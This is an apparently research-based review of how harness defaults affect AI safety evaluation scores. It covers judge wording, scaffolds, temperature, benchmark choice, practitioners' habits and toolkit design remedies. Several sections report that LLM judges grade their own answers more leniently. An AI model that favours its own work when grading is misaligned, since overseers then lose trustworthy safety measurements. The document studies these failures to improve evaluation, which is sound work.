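Some harness settings can affect a safety score by changing the model's answers, and others by changing only how those answers are graded. If a model's harmful-response rate doubles, its users may face a greater risk if the cause is a new scaffold, but not if it is a new judge.

Researchers have measured both kinds of effect, mostly in 2026. Because they varied the settings themselves rather than observing other people's choices, their work can show sensitivity (changing a default changes the result) but not persistence (users leave the default in place).

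### Rewording the judge's instructions

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested how much the judge's instructions matter. Six models each answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench once. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded the saved answers under 12 versions of the instructions. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behavior.

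Zhang told the judge to assess an answer either claim by claim or as a whole, and either described the judge as an expert in AI safety or used neutral language. Zhang wrote three differently worded versions for each of the four combinations. The table shows the harmful-response rate for one of the six models, DeepSeek V3.

| Instructions | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
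| Claim by claim, expert | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Claim by claim, neutral | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Whole answer, expert | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Whole answer, neutral | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

Suppose a company deploys only models with a harmful-response rate below 20%. DeepSeek V3 would pass under three of the 12 versions and fail under nine, even though its answers are the same in all 12. In the top row, it would pass with either of the first two wordings and fail badly with the third. A manager who saw only one of these figures would have no reason to suspect that it depended on the wording.

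Rewording alone produced most of the variation. Averaged over the six models, the highest and lowest rates differed by 13.4 points across all 12 versions, and by up to 10.8 points among the three wordings of a single combination. It is unclear why the third wordings were so strict. In the expert versions, the third wording called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" and the first called it a "senior AI safety evaluator", a difference few people would expect to matter.

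Some models were much less affected. GPT-4.1's rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%, and it would pass the 20% limit under every version, as would Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 versions, but the wording often changed the order of models with similar rates, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The effect also depended heavily on the type of request. The rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they probably account for most of the overall variation. A bank that tests only for fraud might see a much smaller effect, since the rate for cybercrime requests varied by 3.5 points.

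Zhang's design isolates the effect of the instructions well because the answers and the judge stayed the same. It can't show which version is right, because no humans labelled the answers. The main analysis also used only one judge, and another might be more or less sensitive to wording.

### Judges that barely respond to a new definition

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether users can control a judge by telling it what they mean by "safe". They used 13 judges, three of them built specifically for safety. They started with a conventional safety policy and altered it. One variant treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, including a neutral request for information.

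On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new definitions required judges to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average. Removing the definition made almost no difference to accuracy under the conventional policy. The judges seem to have relied mainly on an idea of safety they learned in training.

To check whether the judges had simply misinterpreted the new rules, Alloula and colleagues also presented the task as sorting prompts into classes 1 and 2, with the same rules but no mention of safety. The judges then adapted more than twice as well, though still imperfectly, so the word "safe" seems to have made them follow the rules less well than they could.

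Zhang found that phrasing changed the results substantially even when the definition of harm stayed the same. Alloula and colleagues changed the definition itself and found that the results changed too little. Both can be true because a judge's verdicts can depend heavily on phrasing and only slightly on what a policy requires. This is bad for users, who may think that writing down a standard settles which one the judge applies.

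The bank from the earlier example might forbid any message written in its name, even a harmless one. Putting that policy into the judge's instructions may not be enough to make the judge apply it. The bank could check by having the judge grade a few answers that its policy forbids but most policies would allow. Alloula and colleagues mainly tested judges on users' requests, but they report similar results for models' answers.

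### How to count unclear answers

The same judge labels can produce different scores under different scoring rules. HELM Safety scores an unclear answer as 0.5. This choice matters more when such answers are common, and Shaik and colleagues found that they were very common among small models.

They compared two judges on 16 of their 26 models. On HarmBench, GPT-4o labelled about 7% of the answers harmful, 38% safe and 55% unclear. HELM's rule gives these answers an average score of 0.66. Counting the unclear answers as harmful would lower the average to 0.38, and counting them as safe would raise it to 0.93.

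The way unclear answers are counted also affects how models rank. Across the different counting methods, a model's rank on HarmBench moved by 7.4 places on average. On Simple Safety Tests, where only 6% of answers were unclear, it moved by less than one place. Using Llama 3.1 405B as the judge reduced the HarmBench figure to 4.5 places. One judge chose "harmful" and the other "safe" for only 4% of HarmBench answers. Most of their disagreements were about whether an answer was unclear.

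These models had at most four billion parameters, and many of the answers labeled unclear were hard to interpret or off topic. Larger models get that label far less often, so the rule for counting unclear answers should matter less for them. But for a company choosing a small model to run on a phone, the rule could decide which one looks safest.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

Inspect's default of letting a model grade itself would matter little if models were as strict with themselves as with others. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether they are. They used tasks where a program can check the result, such as writing a text with no commas or code that passes a particular test. They then looked only at failures and calculated how often each judge wrongly passed them:

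self-preference ratio = share of its own failures the judge passes ÷ average share of other models' failures it passes

A judge that passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. The comparison excludes other models from the judge's family, because the judge may favour those too.

On the coding test, eight of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, although it was the most accurate judge on that test, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so high overall accuracy doesn't rule out self-preference. On the instruction-following test, the effect was smaller and statistically clear for only two judges.

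Results were also mixed on HealthBench, a test of medical advice. Six judges were more lenient with their own answers than with others', four were stricter, and two showed no clear difference. Pombal and colleagues had no program to check these answers, so they used a majority vote of five judges as the correct result. They say this understates the bias, since every model family tested had a vote. GPT-5 still scored its own answers about four points too high, and self-preference shifted some scores by up to ten. A panel of judges reduced the bias on the instruction-following test but did not remove it.

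A judge may pass its own wrong answers because it misread the problem both times, not because it favours itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how a judge treats its own wrong answer with how it treats one from an equally capable model, and counting only the extra leniency towards its own as self-preference. If difficult questions cause the errors, an equally capable outside judge would make about as many, so the user needs a more capable judge.

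It is also unclear how much hiding the author's name reduces a judge's bias toward its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge in one medical test ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and that hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. But Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that self-preference disappeared when judges were not told whose work they were grading. Scores rose when the work was labelled as the judge's own and fell when it was labelled as another's, regardless of who had produced it.

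The difference may come from the tasks. Chae and colleagues had judges grade models' selections, to avoid the effects of writing style. The medical judges graded full written answers and may have given higher scores to style or reasoning like their own. Safety tests usually involve written answers too, so hiding which model wrote an answer is probably not enough to make self-grading reliable.

None of this directly measures how models grade their own safety. *ADVERSA* (2026) tried to with Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, but its 15 conversations were too few to show a difference, and the bias could run in either direction. In Zhang's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its own answers as the second, third or fourth most harmful of the six models, depending on the instructions. It doesn't seem to have favored itself, but this is hard to tell without an outside judge's grades under the same instructions.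 The evidence justifies avoiding self-grading where possible, but doesn't show how much self-grading distorts a safety score.

### Which scaffolds lowered measured safety

Scaffolds can change what a model does as well as how its answers score. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models with 60,112 scored answers. The four tests covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered most questions in four ways:

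- **Direct:** one call to the model, with no scaffold.
- **ReAct:** the model reasons and can call simple tools before answering.
- **Critic:** a second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first copy can revise it.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the task into sub-questions, answers each separately and combines the results.

The table shows the share of safe answers for direct calls, and the change in percentage points under each scaffold.

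| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy test) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

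Only map-reduce lowered the overall score by much. ReAct and the critic each changed it by no more than two points on average, the margin Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent.

Much of the map-reduce effect may come from how the scaffold handled multiple-choice questions. Three of the four tests were multiple choice, and the scaffold usually left the answer options out of the sub-questions. They reappeared only when the model combined its answers. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions and five models. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the models, but none of it for Llama 4. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers with direct calls, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored.

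Map-reduce also appears to have changed the models' behavior. Llama 4 refused 94% of harmful requests when called directly but 83% under map-reduce. GPT-5.2's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 57% to 37%. Splitting up a request may make models more willing to answer in general, which would be dangerous when the request is harmful and an improvement when it is harmless.

A scaffold's effect can differ greatly between models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, but the average across models barely changed. A team therefore can't assume that the average effect applies to its own model.

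A scaffold's built-in instructions may matter more than its structure. In a follow-up with 300 questions about social bias, a chain of four calls with minimal instructions changed each model's accuracy by less than four points. The same chain with forceful instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2 to 22 points. Models more often answered that they could not tell, even when the passage contained the answer. Harnesses that include a scaffold usually include a prompt with it, as Inspect does with `react()`.

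Gringras published most of the analysis plan before collecting the data and used the same questions throughout, so the comparison is unusually careful. However, the near-zero result for ReAct is weak evidence about agents that browse the web or run code, because only about a quarter of the ReAct runs with detailed logs included a tool call. In the rest, the model answered in a single step. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the software for the study, but leaving it out of the analysis still gave a drop of 5.6 points under map-reduce.

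### Multiple choice or written answers

Because of the lost options, Gringras compared multiple-choice and written-answer versions of the same questions. On the sycophancy questions, the average score was 33.7% with multiple choice and 53.3% with written answers. The format also changed which model came first. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 57% to 42% with multiple choice, but lost 60% to 75% with written answers.

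This comparison changes two things. The model has to write an answer instead of picking one, and a judge scores it instead of a program that reads off the chosen letter. The effects of these changes can't be separated using Gringras's figures, and the sycophancy comparison uses only 70 questions. A team that turns a safety test into multiple choice to score it automatically should still expect a different result, and possibly a different top scorer.

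### Temperature and repeated runs

Many safety tests run each prompt only once. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models at every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices a model makes). A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label across the 20 settings.

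Higher temperatures made the labels less stable. Changing the seed altered the label for 7.8% of prompts on average at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.0. But full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of answers, so the models did not look less safe overall. If some answers become worse and others better, the total can stay much the same. A default temperature may therefore matter more to someone who investigates individual failures than to someone who reads only the headline score.

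Some of the instability came from the judge. Larsen took prompts to which a model had given exactly the same answer five times and checked whether the judge labeled all five the same way. The labels differed for nine of 154 such prompts with Qwen 2.5, but only one of 643 with Llama 3.1. The judge ran at its provider's default temperature of 1.0, much as Inspect's judge often does. Copyright requests were again the least stable, which suggests that harm in these requests is hard for both models and judges to identify.

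Asking each question many more times can greatly increase the share of questions that get at least one harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five models. With one answer per question, always using the most likely next word, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers per question at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Qwen 2.5 7B went from the same 1.6% to 64%.

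Both figures can be correct, because they describe different risks. The first is closer to what a typical user would see, and the second to what a persistent criminal or a very large number of users could obtain. Judge errors also matter more when a single harmful answer among 10,000 is enough to count. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 at random, it would flag at least one for about 63% of questions. An error rate that high probably doesn't explain the Llama result, since Olmo 3 7B reached only 18% with the same judge.

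Both studies tested only small models, with at most about 14 billion parameters. Larger models may be more consistent.

### Swapping tests and scoring methods

A ready-made test usually includes both a set of prompts and a way of scoring the answers. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the two by taking five safety tests and scoring the answers to each test's prompts with all five scoring methods. Each of 13 open models answered each prompt once, so all five methods scored the same answers.

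Five scoring methods, applied to the same set of answers, labelled between about 12% and 97% of them unsafe. The highest rate came from the ForbiddenQuestions method, which labels an answer unsafe if it engages with the question at all. The lowest came from the JailbreakBench method, which counts an answer as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details. The other three methods gave rates of about 45%, 35% and 29%.

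Overall, changing the scoring method moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 points across scoring methods and 9.9 across sets of prompts. Scoring mattered more for eight of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample was small. Each scoring method combines a judge, a set of instructions and a pass mark, so the study can't show which matters most.

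Rankings changed least at the extremes. Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest models, and two models modified to stop them refusing requests always ranked among the four least safe. Models fine-tuned for a specialist field moved much more, and one finance model's rank varied across nine of the 13 places. Companies often choose between models like these, so the test they pick may decide which one looks safer.

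This matches Zhang's finding that changing the grading instructions mostly reordered models with similar rates. Any reasonable test will probably identify a model that refuses almost nothing. A small difference between two ordinary models means much less unless it also appears with a different judge or test.

How well the tests agreed also depended on the type of harm. Different tests ranked the models similarly for fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the correlation for privacy was only 0.29. The bank could therefore put some trust in a fraud ranking from a single test, but it should check a privacy ranking against at least one other test.

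## Do evaluators of language models leave the defaults in place?

No one seems to have published an observational study of which default settings people change when they use a harness for language models, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have interviewed people who test language-model products, and one team observed practitioners setting up a judge. Others have examined the judge prompts that come with toolkits and the settings that papers report. Much of this work is about whether a product works well, and only some is about safety.

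### Many teams reject ready-made tests

For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners who check whether language models demean social groups or fail to recognise them. The participants knew of many public datasets, benchmarks and classifiers, but no more than two of them used any given tool. All 12 had turned down public tools that were not specific enough to their product, and many wrote their own tests from company data. Half were uncomfortable using any public dataset, because the model might have been trained on the questions.

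These 12 people are probably not typical. Harvey and colleagues emailed 73 practitioners they did not know and got one interview, so most participants came through other routes, such as professional networks and referrals. The researchers warn that people who had struggled with public tools were probably more likely to take part.

Other interviews gave similar results, however. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. None ran a large benchmark suite on their product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless". Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying out prompts and assessing the answers by feel. Seventeen collected user feedback and 15 worked with experts in the relevant field, but only three used a judge. The interviews were in early 2025, so judges may be more common now.

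*More than Marketing?* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 people in research, product development and policy. One software developer had never seen anyone use a benchmark to decide whether to launch a product. Another participant got "very nervous" when colleagues proposed doing so, which suggests that it does happen. This participant, who develops safety tests, found public ones unsuitable because the company defines safety in its own way. In general, a bad score was more likely to stop a model than a good score was to get it approved, so a benchmark, like the 0.8 threshold, is more useful as a warning.

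### Writing a test is different from choosing its settings

These interviews are good evidence that many practitioners don't accept whatever test is available, but much weaker evidence about whether they change default settings. Inspect has no default test, so practitioners who choose tests carefully are making a choice that Inspect leaves to them. A team can write all of its own prompts and still never name a judge, in which case the model grades its own answers.

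Harvey and colleagues also asked about reliability, meaning whether a tool gives similar results when people use it in similar ways. Participants cared about this in principle, but none reported rejecting a public tool over poor reliability. The team attributes this to participants first checking whether a tool measured the right thing and suited their product, which tools often did not. People who rarely get as far as checking reliability seem unlikely to ask whether the judge's temperature or wording affects the score.

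*Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) comes closest to direct observation. It studied 15 employees of one company who set up judges for six tasks in EvalAssist, software that offered four judge models and let users write the grading criteria. When the judge assessed one answer at a time, the most common change was to make the criteria more specific (37%), followed by switching to another judge (18%). So practitioners do change the judge when the software makes it easy. But EvalAssist required them to pick the first judge themselves, so the study can't show whether they would have replaced a default.

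EvalAssist also sent the judge a built-in prompt that participants could not see. Some added their own instructions, such as telling the judge to review each summary independently. The researchers suggest that participants did this because they didn't know what instructions the judge already had. Inspect's users can read its default template, but they have to look for it.

### Toolkit makers copy one another's judges

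Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined 27 default judge configurations from eight vendors' frameworks, including Promptfoo and OpenAI Evals. Nine of them derive from a single prompt, which Gozel traced through a distinctive typing error they share.

All nine tell the judge to work through the problem step by step with the answer already visible. Gozel cites an experiment in which judges given this instruction still accepted 72% of wrong answers, while judges that had to commit to their own solution before seeing the answer accepted about 1%. None of the 24 configurations that could use the second method do so.

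Toolkit developers, then, also keep defaults that they inherit. Gozel describes these templates as the ones practitioners copy when they begin. This is plausible, but the audit covers the contents of the frameworks, not how people use them. A default may also change for users who keep it. Between two recent versions, DeepEval's developers removed the phrase "otherwise I WILL DIE" from two of its judge prompts. Anyone relying on those prompts got the new wording with the update, and even small changes in wording can affect a judge's verdicts.

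Researchers also tend to choose judges from the same model family. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, of which 36 used a judge from OpenAI's GPT family and 27 used no other family. Defaults might explain this, but researchers may equally have picked GPT because it was well known or because their university already paid for it. A comparison like the one in the brain-imaging survey would help distinguish these explanations, since Promptfoo's default judge comes from OpenAI and Vally's from Anthropic.

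Public code could provide more direct evidence, but nobody seems to have examined it for harness settings as Das and colleagues did for fairness functions. A researcher could search for uses of Inspect's `model_graded_qa()` that don't name a judge. The count would overstate how often models grade themselves, because a user can also assign the judge on the command line, which leaves no trace in the code.

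### What papers and model reports disclose

Published papers often leave out the details that would show whether their authors kept a default. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found that 92% of the papers it reviewed named the language model they used, but only 16% gave the exact version. About 70% printed their prompts word for word. The review covers all uses of language models in that field, not just their use as judges. Reporting is also an imperfect sign of what people chose, because authors may report a temperature of 1.0 that was simply the default, or change the temperature without reporting it.

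Some researchers assume that people keep the defaults. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran its judges at the default temperature "to reflect real-world usage". Zhang writes that safety benchmarks typically treat the judge's setup as a fixed detail. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) argues that judges' ease of use may encourage people to run evaluations without specifying their purpose. All of this may well be true, but none of these papers measured how often it happens.

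Not every evaluation keeps the default judge. *SoSBench* (2025), a test of dangerous scientific knowledge, compared several ready-made judges and one of its own with human labels before choosing. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) wrote one judge prompt, used it for six public safety benchmarks and printed it in full. But a HarmBench score from that prompt isn't comparable with one from a different judge, although both would be called HarmBench scores. Researchers who want to compare their results with earlier ones therefore have a good reason to keep a benchmark's default judge, even if they could design a better one.

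Developers' own reports usually contain too little detail to show whether they kept the default settings. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rated 186 reports that developers published with new models. The ratings covered seven topics, including bias, privacy and sensitive content, and ran from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). Developers averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for evaluations by outsiders. The gap is partly due to how the team collected sources. It searched for outside studies that evaluated these topics, so few of them could score 0, whereas it counted developers' reports even if they ignored a topic. Still, a score of 1 means only a vague mention, so a reader could not learn from a typical developer's report on these topics which judge or settings produced a result.

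Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that developers cite benchmark scores in these reports and that independent auditors use the scores to advise on deployment. It is unclear how many developers rely on the same few safety benchmarks, but even different benchmarks can share a default. Three of the five that Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A blind spot in that model could affect all three, which would make their agreement less reassuring than it looks.

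### Teams that adjust the setup themselves

Some companies put a great deal of work into their judges, and for them a package's default judge is at most a starting point. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes two and a half years of checking judges against human labels on live traffic and revising the judges. For one agent, the judge alone was right about whether the agent had completed its task 75.6% of the time, human reviewers alone 67.9%, and the two together 82.1%. The paper reports no confidence intervals for these figures, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

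*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) suggests that teams running agents rarely rely on a judge alone. In its survey, 52% of the 31 people who answered the question used a judge, and 74% had people check the output. In a separate set of 20 case studies, every team that used a judge combined it with human review. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, and the other five had built their own.

Seventeen of those 20 teams had also written their own scaffold. They would have good reason to replace a harness's default scaffold, because testing with `react()` would evaluate a different system from the one their customers use. Survey respondents relied more on existing tools, with 61% using a ready-made framework for their agents.

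Defaults are probably least likely to steer specialist testers. UK AISI, for example, wrote Inspect and so knows its defaults well. Defaults presumably matter most to teams that can install a toolkit but lack the time or staff to check an automated judge against human labels. None of these studies examines that group separately.

### How far the comparison with fairness toolkits holds

There is no direct evidence that evaluators of language models keep default settings, so the claim rests on an analogy with users of fairness toolkits. The two groups are alike in some relevant ways but not all.

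Time pressure affects both groups, but it can lead them either toward ready-made tests or away from them. Many practitioners with a fairness problem said they would look for the fastest available solution, which favours a toolkit. But one of Harvey and colleagues' participants, who rarely got the time to search for public tools, said, "So usually we end up making our own thing." Once a harness is running, a shortage of time probably keeps people using its ready-made tests, because checking the judge means asking people to label answers. Some teams in van der Maden and colleagues' study launched without evaluating at all.

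Expertise is harder to compare. Novices were the most likely to take fairness toolkits at face value, but most of Harvey and colleagues' participants were researchers, scientists or engineers, who might be more sceptical. van der Maden and colleagues included designers and marketing staff, but didn't report whether the less technical participants were more trusting. They also describe an earlier survey of people who worked on text generation, in which 54% believed in using as many metrics as possible. That belief resembles the way fairness practitioners went down a toolkit's list. The participants in van der Maden and colleagues' own study instead chose a few metrics they could act on.

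Official endorsement gave the four-fifths figure much of its authority. Some users may likewise treat Inspect's settings as advice because it comes from a government institute, although nobody has tested this. Popularity can also give authority. A participant in *More than Marketing?* said that people use certain capability benchmarks "because everyone uses them".

There seems to be no equivalent of 0.8 for language models. One of Harvey and colleagues' participants described ending up with a number and having to decide when it would become "problematic". A practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues asked what the company would do if its chatbot scored 0.5 for groundedness (whether its answers match the source documents), and nobody had an answer. Practitioners who have no threshold of their own could easily adopt a preset pass mark such as Vally's.

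Both groups also face demand for a single score. One team told van der Maden and colleagues that it chose the F1 score, which combines two measures of accuracy, because it was the easiest way "to have one number" for coworkers who might not know what F1 meant. The safety-test developer in *More than Marketing?* usually refused to give a single figure and said this drove many model developers "nuts". A harness that displays one main score meets this demand, much as a fairness dashboard does.

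The metric doesn't always come from the software. The team that measured groundedness chose that metric in a meeting because product managers understood it and objected to it least. Colleagues at that company seem to have influenced the choice more than any toolkit did.

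## What can toolkit designers do instead of setting a silent default?

A default is silent when users can get a result without learning that they had a choice. Designers can instead make users choose, help them choose, warn them about mistakes or show them how much the choice matters. Researchers have tried some of these remedies with data scientists, but almost all of the evidence comes from fairness tools and explanation charts, not safety evaluation harnesses.

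### Stopping until the user chooses

The simplest remedy is to remove the default, so the software stops with an error until the user picks a value. Fairlearn's `MetricFrame` already requires a metric, and Inspect lets test authors require users to name a judge. If a bank's fraud test stopped because nobody had named a judge, the bank would at least learn that it needed one.

Nobody seems to have tested forced choice on toolkit users. The organ-donation experiment included a group with no default, but most people can form a view on donation without much help. A practitioner with no view on which judge model to use will probably paste in whichever one the documentation mentions first, which then becomes the default in practice. The data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn and borrowed 0.8 from AIF360 did something similar.

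Each required setting also breaks old scripts and makes the toolkit slower to start using. A harness has dozens of settings, so its developers can't make users decide on all of them. They could raise an error only when a missing setting can invalidate the result and the user can choose it sensibly.

### Questions that lead to a metric

Aequitas's developers publish a decision tree for choosing a fairness metric. The first question is whether the user is concerned about who gets selected or about the model's mistakes. If the concern is mistakes, the choice of metric depends on whether the decision punishes or helps people. A city deciding whom to investigate would compare false positives, because wrongly picking people harms them. A college offering tutoring would compare false negatives, because the students it wrongly passes over are the ones harmed.

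Practitioners can answer these questions without knowing the names of the metrics, but the developers still have influence because they chose the questions in the tree. Some decisions, such as flagging patients for a follow-up visit, also don't clearly punish or help.

The tree itself appears to be untested, but Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Aequitas as a whole in *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*. Twelve data scientists each built one model without help and another at least a day later. For the second model, six used Aequitas and six read a short passage about bias. The team counted how many of 12 responsible practices each person followed, such as examining subgroups or auditing the model for bias.

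The average rose from 3.7 practices to 8.2 with Aequitas, and from 2.8 to 5.7 with the passage. Aequitas users also built fairer models. The team compared how often the models' positive predictions were wrong for disadvantaged people and for everyone else. The ratio between the two rates fell from 2.45 to 1.18, where 1 means equal.

Everyone worked without help first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Bias auditing was also one of the 12 practices counted, so the count partly measured whether people used the tool they had just received. Since a paragraph of text alone doubled the count, some of Aequitas's effect may come from reminding people that fairness matters.

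Aequitas users found the work harder. Their ratings of mental demand rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of effort from 1.0 to 2.8. Average accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.58, but six people are too few to tell whether the drop was due to chance.

### Warnings during the work

Deng and colleagues suggest that toolkits display a warning when a user is about to make a common mistake. Nine of their 11 participants treated sex as a sensitive feature, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by ignoring or deleting such features. None of the seven considered that other columns might reveal the same information. The team also proposes built-in checklists and examples of misuse, but did not build or test any of these ideas.

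Harrison, Bryson and colleagues built and tested warnings of this kind in *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (2024). Retrograde is an extension to JupyterLab, a popular notebook program. It tracks data through the user's code and displays notices at relevant moments. For example, loading a table with a race column brings up a notice about protected attributes. Evaluating a model brings up error rates for each group, even if the user deleted the race column earlier.

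The team randomly assigned 51 data scientists to see notices throughout their work, only near the end, or not at all. Each participant built a model to approve or refuse loans, using invented data in which the lender had approved 60% of white applicants and 13% of Black applicants.

| Result (17 people per group) | No notices | Notices near the end | Notices throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used race or gender to predict approval | 12 | 11 | 5 |
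| Used ZIP code to predict approval | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| Dropped rows with missing data | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Average gap in F1 score between racial groups | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

If notices made no difference, a gap at least as large as 12 against five would still appear about 4% of the time by Fisher's exact test. This is fairly good evidence that warnings work, although the gap is the largest of several differences the team examined. The evidence on timing is weaker, since a gap as large as 11 against five would appear by chance about 8% of the time. One participant did say they had not taken the notices fully into account because "they only popped up at the end".

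The notices had little effect on participants' use of ZIP codes, which can stand in for race. A user can delete a race column with one line of code but needs judgment to decide what to do about a related column, and some participants said they didn't know how to respond. A warning probably works best when the remedy is obvious. Here the obvious remedy was to delete the sensitive column, which Deng and colleagues consider a trap if the user does nothing else.

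Warnings can also frustrate people. Fourteen of the 17 people who saw notices throughout felt limited or stuck, compared with eight of the 17 who saw none. A two-hour study can't show whether people would start dismissing the notices after a few months.

Safety harnesses could use the same approach. A harness can easily detect that a model is about to grade its own answers, and the user can fix the problem by naming another judge.

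### Several results at once

Retrograde's notice about error rates shows five measures for each group side by side. People who saw it built models with more even F1 scores across racial groups, but the average gap in false positive rates was about 0.16 with or without notices. Showing several measures doesn't ensure that people improve all of them.

Showing more results can also be confusing. Some developers were confused by seeing four rankings of a model's features instead of SHAP's usual one, and someone still has to decide which ranking answers the question.

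The order of the results matters too. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) reports how five people used a fairness assessment tool. Three looked at the overall score first and examined individual metrics only if it was low, so a high overall score could keep them from finding a problem in one of the metrics. Four of the five wanted a home page that stated the default values and the reasons for them, with a separate tab for trying other settings. Adding this would take little work and would leave the default in place, but the users' interest in an explanation doesn't show that they would act on it.

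### Running the evaluation many ways

A multiverse analysis runs the same evaluation under every combination of a set of reasonable choices and reports all the results. The method comes from psychology, where researchers use it to check whether a finding depends on how they prepared the data. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) applies it to models that use US census data to predict whether someone has public health insurance.

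They varied three choices about how to evaluate a model:

- compare every racial group with every other, or only the majority with everyone else (two options);
- keep the smaller racial groups in the test data or leave them out (two options);
- test on all of the data or on one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles or US citizens (seven options).

This gives 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate the same model. For each, they calculated the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the gap between groups in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. It runs from 0 (no gap) to 1.

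For 94.5% of the 61,440 models the team trained, the highest and lowest of the 28 results differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 when every group was compared on the full test data, and a perfect 0 under another evaluation.

A careful team would probably see less variation than Simson and colleagues did, because they included options they strongly discourage, such as leaving out small groups. Very small groups may also explain many of the extreme scores. The smallest made up about 0.01% of the data, and if a test set contains only one or two people from a group, that group's error rates can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Because Fairlearn's default uses the largest gap, one such group can push the result close to 1. The study also covers only one prediction task.

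Evaluating one finished model in 28 ways takes little computing. Training thousands of models takes a lot, but a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the most important choices in building a model. In a safety harness, changing the scaffold or temperature requires new answers, but changing the judge's instructions requires only new grades for the existing answers. Zhang's comparison of 12 versions of the instructions still took 28,800 grades.

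Gringras used a similar method to check the results on scaffolds. The drop in safety under map-reduce was statistically significant in all 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and ways of handling unreadable answers. The critic scaffold's effect was less consistent. It slightly lowered the average score in the main analysis, but 74% of 384 exploratory combinations showed a significant improvement in safety. A reader who saw only one of these analyses would be too confident about what the critic does.

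Somebody still has to decide which settings are reasonable, and if a toolkit comes with a list of them, that list is a default too. A dishonest team could also search the results for the most flattering setting and publish only that one. Simson and colleagues call this "fairness hacking" and recommend publishing the full set of results. Neither they nor Gringras tested whether people make better decisions when they see a range of results, and a manager who wants one number might just take the middle of the range.

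### Printing the settings beside the score

SacreBLEU, a package for scoring machine translations, prints each score with a short code that records the software version and the main settings. Safety harnesses could do the same, listing the judge, its version and its instructions, the temperature, the scaffold and the number of ungraded answers.

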